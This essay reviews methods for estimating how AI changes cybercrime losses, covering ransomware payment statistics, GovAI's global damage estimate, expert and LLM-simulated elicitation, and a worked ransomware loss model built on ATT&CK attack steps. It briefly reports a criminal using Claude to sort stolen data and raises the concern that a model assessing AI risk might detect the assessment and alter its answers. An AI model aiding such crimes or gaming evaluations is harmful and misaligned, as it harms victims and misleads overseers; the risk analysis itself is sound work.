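AI could also help criminals get more from the same victim. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) cites a case in which an attacker used Anthropic's model Claude to search stolen data and sort it by intelligence value. The blockchain analysis company Chainalysis reports that ransomware groups experimented with AI negotiation tools in mid-2025 (*Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate*, 2026). Neither case shows that victims paid more as a result.

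Comparing ransoms before and after AI became available would not isolate AI's effect either. Insurance Journal's *Cyber Ransom Attacks Up, but Payments Headed Down on Better Preparedness* (2026) reports that the insurer Cowbell saw average ransom payments fall by about 44% between 2022 and 2025, which Cowbell credits to better negotiation, claims handling and preparation. If AI pushed ransoms up over the same period, these changes would have hidden the increase.

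Business interruption can cost far more than the ransom. Coveware by Veeam's *Cyber Extortion Review* describes two casino companies that ransomware groups attacked within days of each other in 2023. One reportedly paid $15 million, while the other refused and lost an estimated $100 million over ten days of downtime. The two attacks may have done different amounts of damage, so the comparison doesn't prove that paying would have saved the second company $85 million.

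AI could change both how much of a firm shuts down and for how long. If attackers with AI stop 60% of a firm's operations instead of 40%, but its staff use AI to recover in six days instead of ten, the loss falls from 4 to 3.6 days of full output. Sophos found an average recovery time of three weeks in both its 2025 and 2026 reports, but these averages can't show whether two opposite effects cancelled out. There is little evidence on how AI affects attackers' spread through a firm's systems, apart from a hint in Yu and colleagues' trial that it helps them get in more than it helps them spread.

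Liability can take years to settle. *Who Pays?*, Surnow's 2026 analysis for the think tank CSIS, puts the short-term cost of the Equifax data breach at $221.5 million, legal settlements at $575–700 million and court-ordered security improvements at $1 billion or more. An estimate made soon after the breach would have missed most of these costs. Paying a ransom doesn't reliably limit liability. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) recounts that when police took down the LockBit ransomware group in 2024, they found it had kept data it had promised to delete.

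Losses to third parties are the hardest to price. Doyle and Moschetta (2026) write in *Tracking the unseen* that cybercriminals once generally avoided crimes that directly caused death, but now commonly disrupt key services, even when people die because a hospital shuts down. A model that measures losses in dollars must either put a value on those deaths or leave them out.

### Private, insured and social loss

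The firm, its insurer and society can each lose a different amount from the same attack. Take an invented ransomware attack:

| Item | Loss to the firm | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|
| Ransom | $200,000 | $0 or $200,000 |
| Repairs | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Lost profit, of which competitors gain $250,000 | $400,000 | $150,000 |
| Compensation to customers | $100,000 | $0 |
| Customers' losses before compensation | $0 | $250,000 |
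| Total | $1 million | $700,000 or $900,000 |

If the firm's policy has a $100,000 deductible and pays at most $500,000, the insurer pays $500,000 of the firm's $1 million loss. Adding this insured loss to the $1 million would count it twice.

The ransom is a transfer to criminals, so it adds nothing to the total loss if the analyst counts the criminals' gain as a benefit, and $200,000 if the analyst ignores that gain. A government may also count the full amount when the money leaves the country. Even if the ransom is counted as zero, society still loses the time and equipment that criminals spend on attacks, and ransoms can pay for further attacks.

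Loss per successful attack shouldn't include defence spending, because firms pay for defence whether or not an attack succeeds. That spending is still a cost to society, and AI could increase it even if every attack failed.

### GovAI's estimate of yearly damage

To turn a ratio into dollars, an analyst needs a baseline. Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, researchers at the institute GovAI, reviewed 27 estimates of cybercrime damage, which ranged from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. Their own estimate is about $500 billion, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It has three parts:

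| Part | Main source | Calculation | Rounded result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses' direct and response costs | UK government survey of 2,180 businesses | $726 × 3 × 1.4 million firms × 1.8 × 32 | $200 billion |
| Individuals' direct losses | 2020 survey of about 10,000 US adults | $49 × 1.25 ÷ 30% × 267 million adults × 3.8 | $200 billion |
| Defence spending | Market research on security spending | Half of about $200 billion | $100 billion |

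The $726 is the average cost of the most disruptive breach across all UK businesses, including those that had none. In the survey, 43% of businesses reported a breach or attack, and 16% of those suffered a harmful outcome. For that last group, the most disruptive breach cost £8,260 on average. Multiplying by 1.8 adds the public sector, and multiplying by 32 scales the UK economy up to the world's.

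The factor of 3, which accounts for each firm's other incidents, is a judgement. If the worst incident were the only costly one, the factor would be 1 and the business total about $60 billion. If all of the roughly 20 attacks a year on an average affected firm were as costly as the worst, the total would be about $1.2 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues argue that the true total is closer to the low end because a few incidents probably cause most of the damage.

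The calculation for individuals contains an inconsistency. The US survey covered six kinds of crime, so the researchers divide by the share of all cybercrime against individuals that these six make up. They list that share as 14% for 2024 but divide by 30%, the figure from the original study. This gives $207 billion. Using 14% instead would give $444 billion and raise the overall total to about $740 billion.

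The estimate leaves out lost intellectual property, damage to reputation, deaths and national security costs. The researchers say it also leaves out business interruption, but the UK figure they use includes the time of staff who couldn't do their jobs, so the total covers some interruption. Their method implies UK business and public-sector losses of about £4.3 billion a year. The magazine Holyrood reports on UK government research that includes an estimate of £14.7 billion for the cost to the economy and a warning against looking only at victims' immediate costs.

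Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that a 20% rise in the $500 billion of annual damage would add $100 billion a year, which some AI companies have used as a threshold for severe harm. But the $500 billion includes defence spending. If AI raises only the $400 billion of losses, they would have to rise by 25% to reach the threshold. Multiplying all $400 billion by a ratio from hacking trials would also be a mistake, because much of it comes from fraud. In the US survey, bank and credit card fraud accounts for $38 of the $49 average loss, and some of that fraud requires no hacking.

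The researchers acknowledge that we can't determine the effect of AI from the total after the fact. A 20% change is far too small to detect in an estimate whose upper limit is ten times its lower one.

### Why ransom and recovery figures conflict

Figures for ransomware alone, which an analyst modelling that crime might prefer, also differ between sources. These sources include Sophos, Coveware, Chainalysis and FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, whose most recent data is in *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025).

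| Source and measure | Median | Mean | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophos, ransom, 2026 report | $769,000 | Not given | 530 payers with 100 to 5,000 employees |
| Coveware, ransom, second quarter of 2026 | $150,000 | $1.88 million | Coveware's clients who paid |
| FinCEN, ransom, 2024 | $155,257 | About $497,000 per incident | Incidents that US financial institutions reported |
| Chainalysis, ransom, 2025 | $59,556 | Not given | Payments traced on blockchains |
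| Sophos, recovery without ransom, 2026 report | $375,000 | $1.70 million | 2,158 victims, including those who didn't pay |

The estimates conflict partly because they count different victims. In 2024 the median ransom was $155,257 according to FinCEN and $12,738 according to Chainalysis, yet their totals were fairly close, at $734 million and $892 million. Chainalysis probably counts many small payments that no US bank reports. A thousand extra payments of $5,000 would lower the median sharply but add only $5 million to the total.

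Sophos's recovery figure of $1.70 million includes the cost of interruption, because Sophos asked victims what it cost to put right "downtime, people time, device cost, network cost, lost opportunity etc." Adding a separate estimate of lost business would count some of that loss twice.

The UK government's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025* (2025) gives three averages for the cost of a business's most disruptive breach: £1,600 across all businesses that had a breach, £3,550 excluding those that reported no cost, and £8,260 for breaches with a harmful outcome. Applying the £8,260 figure to every business with a breach would overstate the average cost about fivefold.

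The mean recovery cost in Sophos' *The State of Ransomware in the UK 2026* (2026) is $1.49 million, about 140 times the government survey's £8,260. Sophos surveyed only organisations with at least 100 employees that had been hit by ransomware, while the government survey covers businesses of all sizes and much milder incidents. The government's figures are also respondents' own estimates, which the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report* describes as "perceived estimates and not audited economic valuations".

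The mean and median payments by the same firm's clients can also change by very different amounts. In the third quarter of 2025, Coveware's clients paid an average of about $377,000 and a median of $140,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Ransomware Payments Dropped in Q3 2025*. By the second quarter of 2026, the average had risen fivefold but the median only 7%. Coveware attributes the jump in the average mainly to a few large payments, many of them from law firms whose files a group called Silent Ransom had stolen.

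A change in the median is hard to interpret too. The median ransom payment in Chainalysis's data nearly quintupled between 2024 and 2025. The Record attributes this to gangs focusing on larger victims, while a researcher quoted by Chainalysis sees a shift towards small and medium-sized firms. Each could be right about some gangs. The median could also rise with no change in targets if fewer small victims paid.

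These ransom figures cover only victims who paid. In Sophos' survey, attackers encrypted data in 56% of attacks, and 48% of those victims paid, so 27% of all attacks led to a payment. Applying the average ransom to every attack would overstate expected ransom payments almost fourfold.

### Who bears the cost

Surnow argues that small firms and firms outside the United States may suffer the heaviest losses from AI-assisted attacks. Large American companies can afford better defences and tend to get the best models first. Only about 50 organisations had access to Anthropic's Mythos in its first two months, and about 200 after that.

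The Sophos data only partly support the claim about small firms. Organisations with 100 to 250 employees stopped 34% of ransomware attacks before encryption or extortion, compared with 46% for those with 3,001 to 5,000. The smaller organisations were therefore about 1.2 times as likely to suffer harm once attacked. But the median ransom is over 100 times as high in the top revenue band as in the bottom one, so large firms lose more dollars per attack. Small firms can still lose more relative to their size. A $50,000 ransom is 0.5% of annual revenue for a firm that makes $10 million a year, while a $5.7 million ransom is 0.06% for one that makes $10 billion.

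Limited access to the best models matters less when firms share software. If a large software company uses Mythos to find and fix a flaw, its small customers also benefit if they install the fix. Surnow cites a White House attempt to bar foreign firms from using Mythos. This shows that those firms could lose access to the best defensive tools, but it doesn't show that their losses have grown.

Surnow also names relative winners, including agriculture and mining, which had few incidents in 2025, and security companies, whose share prices rose after Anthropic announced its programme for defenders. Attacks on agriculture and mining are infrequent, but each successful one may still be expensive. The security companies' extra revenue is their customers' defence spending, so an analyst shouldn't subtract it from society's losses. An analyst also shouldn't add falls in victims' share prices to their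 other costs, because share prices already reflect the repairs, lawsuits and lost sales that investors expect.

Surnow's argument for liability is stronger in theory. Suppose a security measure costs $80,000 and would prevent expected losses of $50,000 to the firm and $60,000 to its customers. The firm won't buy it, although society would gain $30,000. If the firm had to compensate its customers in full, it would gain that $30,000 itself and would buy the measure. Her examples, such as the Equifax settlement, show who paid after a breach but not whether liability reduced later losses.

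### Heavy tails and trials without losses

Expected annual loss depends on the mean loss per success, which a few very large attacks can dominate. Analysts often describe such losses with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. If *m* is the median and σ the standard deviation of the natural logarithm, then

mean = *m* × e^(σ²/2)

With a median loss of $0.5 million and σ = 2, the mean loss is about $3.7 million. Raising σ to 2.2 increases the mean by 52%, to about $5.6 million, while the median stays at $0.5 million. At σ = 2, 84% of attacks cost less than the mean, and the most expensive 1% account for 37% of all losses.

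The published figures don't give a precise enough estimate of σ. If losses are lognormal, the ratio of mean to median in Coveware's payment data implies a σ of 1.4 for the third quarter of 2025 and about 2.2 for the second quarter of 2026. With a median loss of $0.5 million, the mean would be $1.3 million using the first ratio and $6.3 million using the second.

Sophos' recovery costs imply a σ of about 1.7, but the highest bracket it reports is $10–15 million. In the example with σ = 2, the roughly 4% of attacks that cost more than $15 million cause 62% of the expected loss. According to Chainalysis, the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover did an estimated £1.9 billion (about $2.5 billion) of damage, which is nearly 1,500 times Sophos' mean recovery cost.

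Trials of AI assistance don't measure losses, so they can't detect such changes. If AI raised σ from 2 to 2.2 and changed nothing else, expected losses would rise by half, but a trial would show no uplift. A survey of typical victims wouldn't detect the change either, because the median loss would stay the same.

Even with records of real losses, estimating the average loss precisely would take a lot of data. At σ = 2, the average loss from 100 attacks has a standard error of 73% of the true mean. Reducing that to 10% takes about 5,400 attacks, more than three times the number of ransomware incidents in FinCEN's data for 2024.

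Trials could measure some of what drives losses. Researchers could plant files with stated values in a practice network and record which ones participants take, or time how long defenders need to restore the network. These measurements would help estimate how much damage an attacker does to a given victim, but not which victims criminals would choose. Modellers still rely on expert judgement for that. Murray and colleagues found that experts' uplift estimates varied much more for quantities such as loss per successful attack than for probabilities.

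## Using expert judgement where measurements are missing

Trials of AI assistance do not measure some quantities, such as the number of new attackers or the size of ransoms. Modellers estimate these using expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining numerical estimates and ranges from experts. The US nuclear regulator uses it to estimate the risks of power plant accidents, which are too rare for their risks to be calculated from past cases.

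*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 22 experts, describes expert elicitation as partly a way to compensate for weak tests of AI. Experts would have to guess less if the tests were more like real attacks.

### From benchmark tasks to loss factors

Murray and colleagues ask experts to link each factor in the loss model to an AI model's benchmark results. They acknowledge that uplift trials give richer evidence, but trials are expensive and cover only particular AI models, which soon become outdated. Researchers can cheaply run a benchmark on each new model, so the experts need to make the link only once.

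The team looked at about two dozen cyber benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because the questions were multiple-choice or another AI graded the answers. The two it kept, Cybench and BountyBench, don't test the ability to deceive people, so experts had to judge AI's effect on phishing from its skill at unrelated technical tasks.

The modellers then rank each benchmark's tasks by difficulty. For Cybench, they use how long the fastest human team took. BountyBench has no such measure, so a language model ranked its tasks in four ways, and a security expert checked part of the combined ranking. The modellers choose five tasks from each benchmark, ranging from easy to hard. For each factor and each task, they ask what value the factor would take if that task were the hardest the attackers' AI could solve. The AI counts as solving a task if it succeeds more than nine times in ten on that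 task and on all easier ones.

The experts follow the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s. In a Delphi study, experts make estimates separately, read an anonymous summary of the group's estimates and reasons, and revise their own. Under IDEA, they also discuss the question to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence. They don't have to agree, because the organisers combine the revised estimates mathematically.

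Each answer consists of four numbers, such as a lowest plausible value of 25%, a highest of 65%, a best guess of 40%, and 80% confidence that the true value lies between those bounds. The modellers fit a beta distribution, a curve defined between 0 and 1, so that about 80% of the area under it lies between 25% and 65%. The Monte Carlo simulation draws its values from these distributions. If experts are too confident, the simulated losses will look more certain than they are.

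This procedure treats AI ability as a single scale, on which a model that solves a hard task also solves every easier one. Real models are less consistent than this. GPT-6 Astra, for example, attacks networks far more reliably than it evades detection, so one position on the scale can't describe both abilities.

Murray and colleagues also tested whether their expert reviewers would notice bad baseline values. They falsified three of the 12 probabilities that one reviewer was due to check, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This result is encouraging, but a test of one reviewer on three numbers is too small to estimate how often reviewers miss errors.

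### A first study of one attack step

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, first tried the approach on a single factor: the probability that a criminal group, having already tricked its way into a large American company, succeeds in creating and deploying malware there. Professional forecasters had estimated this probability at 25% without AI.

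The researchers invited 20 experts to a two-hour online workshop. Eleven accepted and seven answered every question, but the researchers excluded two who had misread the questions, so the results for the harder tasks come from five experts. They estimated that the AI models of the time would raise the probability to 30–35%, and a model able to solve the hardest Cybench tasks to 40–65%.

Much of that last range comes from a split between two discussion groups. Group A reasoned that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI that solves hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real malware development is messier than contest puzzles and that few people know how to use AI well for it. The published estimates for the fourth of the five tasks show how the discussion affected them:

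| Group | First estimates | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |

The members of each group moved closer together, while the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 to 25 percentage points. The five estimates should therefore count as closer to two independent opinions than to five. An analyst who had consulted only one group would have concluded that experts nearly agree. With the other factors unchanged, using group B's average multiplies expected losses by 1.3, and using group A's multiplies them by 2.3.

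The participants' questions suggest that they were also imagining different attacks. They asked how well the company defended itself, how long the criminals had, and whether the AI could solve the task every time or only once. Some felt pushed towards higher numbers because the tasks came in order of difficulty. AI models now solve all of Cybench, so the estimates for the hardest tasks are no longer hypothetical, but they are hard to check because there are few records of failed attacks.

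### Nine experts and a whole loss model

For the study published in December 2025, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. Each expert gave 50 estimates for the model of ransomware against small firms, covering ten factors with five tasks for each. They gave a range and a reason for every estimate, then revised their estimates after an online discussion. One such model can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

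The experts disagreed more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the tasks became harder. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100%, so a 60% probability can rise by a factor of 1.67 at most, while the number of attackers has no such limit. The disagreement still carries over to the total loss, because three of the four factors in the loss formula are quantities.

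The simulation gives each of the nine experts equal weight, so a single expert can have a large effect on the result. If eight experts' answers implied an average loss of $100 million a year and the ninth's implied $1 billion, the combined average would be $200 million, twice what eight of the nine estimated. In the study, the human experts' average for total loss was higher than at least three-quarters of the simulated values, which suggests that a minority of very high estimates raised the average in a similar way.

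Murray and colleagues checked whether experts whose best guesses were far from the group's average also gave wider ranges, as one might expect if they knew their colleagues disagreed. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, so some hardly adjusted their confidence. One expert gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently overlooking it, and another gave the same answer for all five tasks.

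### Language models as simulated experts

Nine loss models require thousands of estimates, too many for a human panel. Murray and colleagues therefore asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security experts, each with a written profile. The researchers could compare its answers with human ones only for the ransomware model that the nine human experts had worked on.

The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower, by up to 70%. For the increase in total losses, the human estimate could be more than ten times the simulated one. Gaps of 70% can produce such a difference when they multiply. If the simulated experts estimate both the number of attackers and the attempts per attacker at 70% below the human figures, their estimate of total attempts is 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of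 the human one, so the human estimate is about 11 times the simulated one. The human experts' distribution of total losses was also more lopsided, which raised its average further.

The other eight models rely only on simulated experts to estimate the effect of AI. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their totals may therefore be too low. That would follow if the human panel's estimates are right, but nobody has shown that they are.

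Other research suggests that the direction of the gap depends on the language model. In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026), five language models rated the risk in a set of security scenarios lower, on average, than senior human experts did. But Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, reran the ransomware study with two other language models and got one panel close to the humans and one far above them. For an AI that can solve the hardest task, the panels' median estimates imply these multiples of the baseline:

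| Panel | Attackers | Attempts per attacker | Total attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 4 |
| Nine human experts | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 17.5 | 4.5 | 79 |

Multiplying medians gives only a rough total, but the choice of language model clearly makes a large difference. The written reasons don't explain the gap, because both simulated panels mentioned the same limits on attackers, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but attached very different numbers to them.

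Giving one language model several expert profiles adds little variety to its answers. In the first round, different profiles on the same language model gave answers 2.4 percentage points apart, compared with 4.8 points for the same profile on different language models. After the simulated experts exchanged views, the differences fell to 0.5 and 4.4 points. An analyst who uses simulated experts should use several language models and count the differences between their answers as part of the uncertainty.

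The main advantage of simulated experts is that an analyst can repeat the study. The GPT-5.1 version of the ransomware study cost about $11 and took 11 minutes. Repeating the study helped Lorenz and Fritz find an ambiguity in the original questions. The information sheet gave a payment rate of 30% and an average ransom of $550,000 among victims who pay. The human experts started from $550,000, but eight of the ten simulated experts started from 30% of that, or $165,000, which is the average over all victims. After Lorenz and Fritz clarified that they wanted the amount among victims who pay, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human medians.

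Either figure can be correct, depending on whether the loss model multiplies by the payment rate elsewhere. Using the wrong one changes expected ransom payments by a factor of 3.3. Human panels can misread questions too, but it is rarely practical to reconvene nine experts to test a new wording.

### Whether accurate benchmark predictions validate loss estimates

Lorenz and Fritz also tested their simulated panels on questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a benchmark, showed the panel the other agents' scores and descriptions, and asked it to predict the missing score. Across three benchmarks, the correlation between predicted and true scores was 0.91 to 0.98 for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, and the average error was about 5 or 6 percentage points. Averaging the other agents' scores gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

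The correlation within each type of task fell to 0.3 or below when the researchers hid the names of agents and benchmarks, so the panels were clearly using knowledge about the agents. On BountyBench, though, part of the high overall correlation came from knowing that agents are much better at repairing flaws than at finding them. The correlation within each type of task was 0.71.

These results only weakly support estimates of real losses. The panels predicted a hidden score in a table whose other entries they could see, but no such table exists for the number of criminal groups at each level of AI ability. On one of the benchmarks, the largest error occurred when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen. Someone estimating the effect of a new, more capable AI is in the same position. A loss model also needs reliable ranges as well as accurate best guesses, and the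 panels' ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz treat accurate benchmark predictions as a minimum requirement. A panel that failed this test would deserve no trust, but they accept that passing it can't prove that its estimates of unobservable quantities are correct. Agreement with human experts can't prove this either. When Lorenz and Fritz reran the early 2025 malware study, GPT-5.1's answers differed from group A's by 5 points on average, but the two human groups differed by 16.6, so GPT-5.1 couldn't have closely matched both.

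Jackson and colleagues also raise a concern about circularity, because language models are estimating the danger of systems much like themselves. A more capable model might detect that it is part of a risk assessment and change its answers. They still recommend using simulated estimates, combined with human oversight, because human experts are scarce.

### Asking for total damage directly

A critic of SaferAI's method argued, in an online exchange with its developers, that experts would estimate total damage better if asked for it directly. They could then use everything they know about a new AI model, not just its benchmark scores, and allow for effects that the loss model leaves out, such as defenders responding to heavier losses. The critic also thought agreement on narrow questions can be misleading. If experts agree about every step but not about the total, they must disagree about how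 the steps combine, and the modeller's formula hides that disagreement.

Jakub Krys of SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about. If asked for a total, each expert might imagine a different attack, and nobody could tell whether they disagreed about the facts or the question. A breakdown also shows which factors contribute most to the loss, so defenders know where to spend money. But he conceded that the benefit of narrow questions might disappear when the modeller combines the answers, and that SaferAI had not compared the two approaches.

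The early 2025 study supports his point about interpretation, since its participants assumed different defences and deadlines even for a single step. A question about total damage requires far more assumptions. Still, direct questions can work. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI reached certain capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Two answers per expert were enough to estimate a fivefold uplift, although nobody can yet check it. Halstead and Righetti's survey on computer worms also asked experts to estimate losses directly.

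Research on forecasting gives some support both to estimating a number directly and to estimating its parts and multiplying them. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) reanalysed two earlier studies that compared these methods. Multiplying the parts was more accurate for nine problems whose answers were extreme and uncertain, but not for six others. They then collected 1,078 estimates from 280 people on ten new problems, and multiplying the parts again helped with extreme and uncertain values.

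The total cost of cybercrime is extreme and uncertain, so these results favour splitting it into attackers, attempts, success probability and loss. They give much less reason to split the success probability into ten steps, because a probability such as 40% is not extreme. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop also doubted that very detailed models are worthwhile when data are poor, because the detail can make a result look more accurate than it is.

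Multiplying estimates compounds errors in the same direction, as MacGregor warns in the review *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*. SaferAI's procedure makes such errors likely because the same person estimates every factor, often from the same benchmark tasks. An expert who overestimates how much those tasks show about real attacks will probably overestimate AI's effect on every factor.

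Multiplying probabilities over a long chain of steps can instead make the estimate too low. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* discusses this worry, which could arise, for example, because forecasters don't fully allow for the link between success at one step and success at the next. With ten steps, estimating 80% for each when the true figure is 90% gives an overall probability of 11% instead of 35%. Some of this error cancels in a ratio if it affects the baseline equally.

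Breaking up a question also doesn't make people less overconfident. Connolly and Dean's *Decomposed Versus Holistic Estimates of Effort Required for Software Writing Tasks* reports two experiments in which programming students estimated how long projects would take them. Almost half of the actual times fell in the extreme 1% tails of the students' ranges, where only about 2% should have been. Estimating each subtask separately did not reduce this overconfidence.

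None of these experiments involved cyber losses, and there is little wider evidence. The forum post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* quotes a review of forecasting research that found several successes but described many other proposals as resting on "an act of faith". A useful test would have the same experts use both methods on something they can check later. Krys would like to collect direct estimates of total damage alongside the detailed models and use them to find unrealistic parts of those models. Murray and colleagues hope to publish predictions of uplift trials' results before the trials start. Such predictions could show whether experts judge success probabilities well, but not whether they can estimate how many criminals will attack or how much victims will lose.

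## A worked model of ransomware against small firms

Murray and colleagues publish all the inputs for one of their nine loss models, ransomware against small firms, so anyone can repeat the calculation and see which inputs matter most. The attackers are level OC3 criminal groups of about ten people. Their victims have 75 to 250 employees and annual revenue of $10–50 million. Each group is an affiliate, meaning it uses a larger criminal operator's ransomware and gives the operator a share of each ransom. The group breaks in through a known flaw in the firm's internet-facing software, copies the firm's data, encrypts the originals and demands payment.

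### From 700 affiliates to $102 million

Nobody has counted the groups that carry out this exact attack, so Murray and colleagues work down from a larger number. LockBit, once the most active ransomware operator, had about 190 affiliates at its peak. They assume 150 affiliates for each of the three largest operators and 50 for each of five others, or 700 in all, and then keep only those that fit the scenario:

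| Affiliates that | Assumed share | Number left |
|---|---|---|
| Exist at all | | 700 |
| Are ten-person groups at level OC3 | One third | About 200 |
| Attack firms of this size | 40% | 80 |
| Both steal and encrypt data | 40% | 32 |
| Get in by exploiting a flaw | 29% | About 10 |

The share of groups that both steal and encrypt data is the least certain estimate. Murray and colleagues cite other sources that report data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, and a share that high would at least double the number of groups and the final loss. But some of those cases probably involved theft without encryption, so the true share may lie between the model's estimate and those figures. They give the number of groups a range of 1 to 40.

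For the number of attempts each group makes, they compare three estimates:

| Reasoning | Attempts per group per year |
|---|---|
| Labour: about five working days per attempt and six members attacking, halved because a small group couldn't manage so many attacks at once | 150 |
| Past results: 3–4 successes per person per year, at a 10% success rate | 350 |
| Income: one paid ransom a month, at a 10% success rate and a 30% chance of payment | 400 |

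The researchers choose 200 attempts per group per year, with a range of 75 to 500. The estimates of 350 and 400 both assume a 10% success rate, but the finished model uses 6.4%, which would raise them to about 550 and 625. A second problem would lower them. The 3–4 successes per person come mostly from dividing an operator's victims by its affiliates, as if each affiliate were one person, but elsewhere the researchers assume about 3,000 people in the 700 affiliates, or roughly four each. LockBit and RansomHub, another large operator, had about three and six victims per affiliate per year. With four people per affiliate, that would be 7 to 14 victims for a group of ten. At a 6.4% success rate, 200 attempts produce about 13 successes a year, so 200 fits these records better than the estimates behind it do.

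The 6.4% is the product of nine steps:

| Step (ATT&CK tactic) | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Get into the network (Initial Access) | 60% | 25–90% |
| Run malicious code (Execution) | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gain administrator rights (Privilege Escalation) | 70% | 25–90% |
| Map the network (Discovery) | 85% | 70–95% |
| Reach other machines (Lateral Movement) | 65% | 50–80% |
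| Gather valuable data (Collection) | 90% | 75–95% |
| Stay in contact with the malware (Command and Control) | 90% | 80–100% |
| Copy the data out (Exfiltration) | 85% | 70–90% |
| Encrypt files and disable recovery (Impact) | 80% | 60–90% |
| Whole attack | 6.4% | |

Murray and colleagues set the two preparatory tactics among the other five to 100%. They leave out the remaining three because the attack can succeed without them or because other steps already include them.

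The evidence for these values is mostly indirect. For running malicious code, the researchers estimate 50%, with a very wide range. They reason that about half of companies have advanced detection software, but small firms often lack staff to act on its alerts, and attackers can try again. The lower bound of 60% for the last step comes from a report that 58% of backups fail during recovery. Neither value is based on a count of how often ransomware groups fail at that step.

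The loss per successful attack is the expected ransom plus the cost of recovery. Sophos put the median ransom payment for firms in this revenue band at $106,000. Murray and colleagues convert this to a mean of about $550,000, using the ratio of mean to median ransom demands in an earlier Sophos survey. They assume that 30% of victims pay, which makes the expected ransom $165,000. Recovery, including downtime, adds $650,000, for a total of $815,000.

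The baseline is therefore about 128 successful attacks a year (10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4%). At about $0.8 million per attack, annual losses are about $102 million, or $104 million without rounding.

Recovery costs make up 80% of the loss, so errors in the ransom estimate have a limited effect. In Sophos' 2026 survey, the median payment by firms with revenue below $50 million was $50,000. Using that figure and keeping the same payment rate and ratio of mean to median would lower the estimated loss per attack by 11%.

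### Two plausibility checks

Murray and colleagues first check what the criminals would earn. Each group collects about $2.1 million in ransoms a year (200 × 6.4% × $165,000), or $210,000 per member. Each member keeps perhaps $150,000 after paying the operator's share of about 20% and other costs. A cybersecurity professional in Russia earns about $30,000. The researchers find the criminals' earnings plausible, though low compared with the $1.9 million that one convicted LockBit affiliate extorted over three years.

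They then scale the result up to all ransomware. If all of the roughly 3,000 people working as affiliates collected as much per person as the ten groups' 100 members, ransoms worldwide would total about $600 million a year. Chainalysis first counted $813 million for 2024 and later raised that figure to $892 million.

Neither check tests the estimate of ten groups, because income per member doesn't depend on the number of groups and that number cancels out in the worldwide total. With 20 groups, the ransoms would double, but so would the number of people sharing them, and the scaled-up total would still be about $600 million. Both checks also cover only ransoms, which are a fifth of the modelled loss. The other four-fifths is the recovery cost, which is based only on Sophos' survey.

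### Adding the AI of late 2025

Murray and colleagues re-estimate the factors for attackers with unrestricted access to the best AI of late 2025, and again for "saturation", the point at which an AI can reliably perform every task in Cybench and BountyBench. Both sets of published values come from a language model simulating five security experts.

Multiplying the most likely values gives a quick estimate of AI's effect. Murray and colleagues don't publish this multiplication, so the ratios and totals below are not their results but simple arithmetic on their inputs:

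| Factor | Baseline | Late-2025 AI | Ratio | Share of increase (logarithms) | Ratio at saturation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 1.20 | 20% | 1.77 |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 215 | 1.08 | 8% | 1.25 |
| Success probability | 6.4% | 11.0% | 1.71 | 59% | 2.20 |
| Loss per success | $815,000 | $915,000 | 1.12 | 13% | 1.16 |
| Annual loss | $104 million | $258 million | 2.5 | 100% | 5.7 |

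The loss per successful attack is easy to miscalculate because the two ransom figures measure different things. The baseline ransom of $165,000 already includes the 30% chance of payment, but the published ransom with late-2025 AI, $627,000, is what a victim pays if it pays. Multiplying that by the new 34% chance of payment gives $211,000, and recovery costs add $703,000. Using the full $627,000 instead would give a loss ratio of 1.63 and the wrong conclusion that AI multiplies annual losses by 3.6.

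Part of the rise in success probability does not come from AI. The researchers asked for no new estimates of the four steps with a baseline of at least 85%, yet their published values changed. The probability of successfully copying the data out, for example, rose from 85% to 91%. The changes presumably come from fitting curves to the ranges. Holding these four steps at their baseline values lowers the success ratio from 1.71 to 1.63 and the overall ratio from 2.5 to 2.4.

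The other estimates are noisy too. The chance of payment rises from 30% to 34% with late-2025 AI and then falls back to 30% at saturation, although it's hard to see why better AI would make victims less likely to pay.

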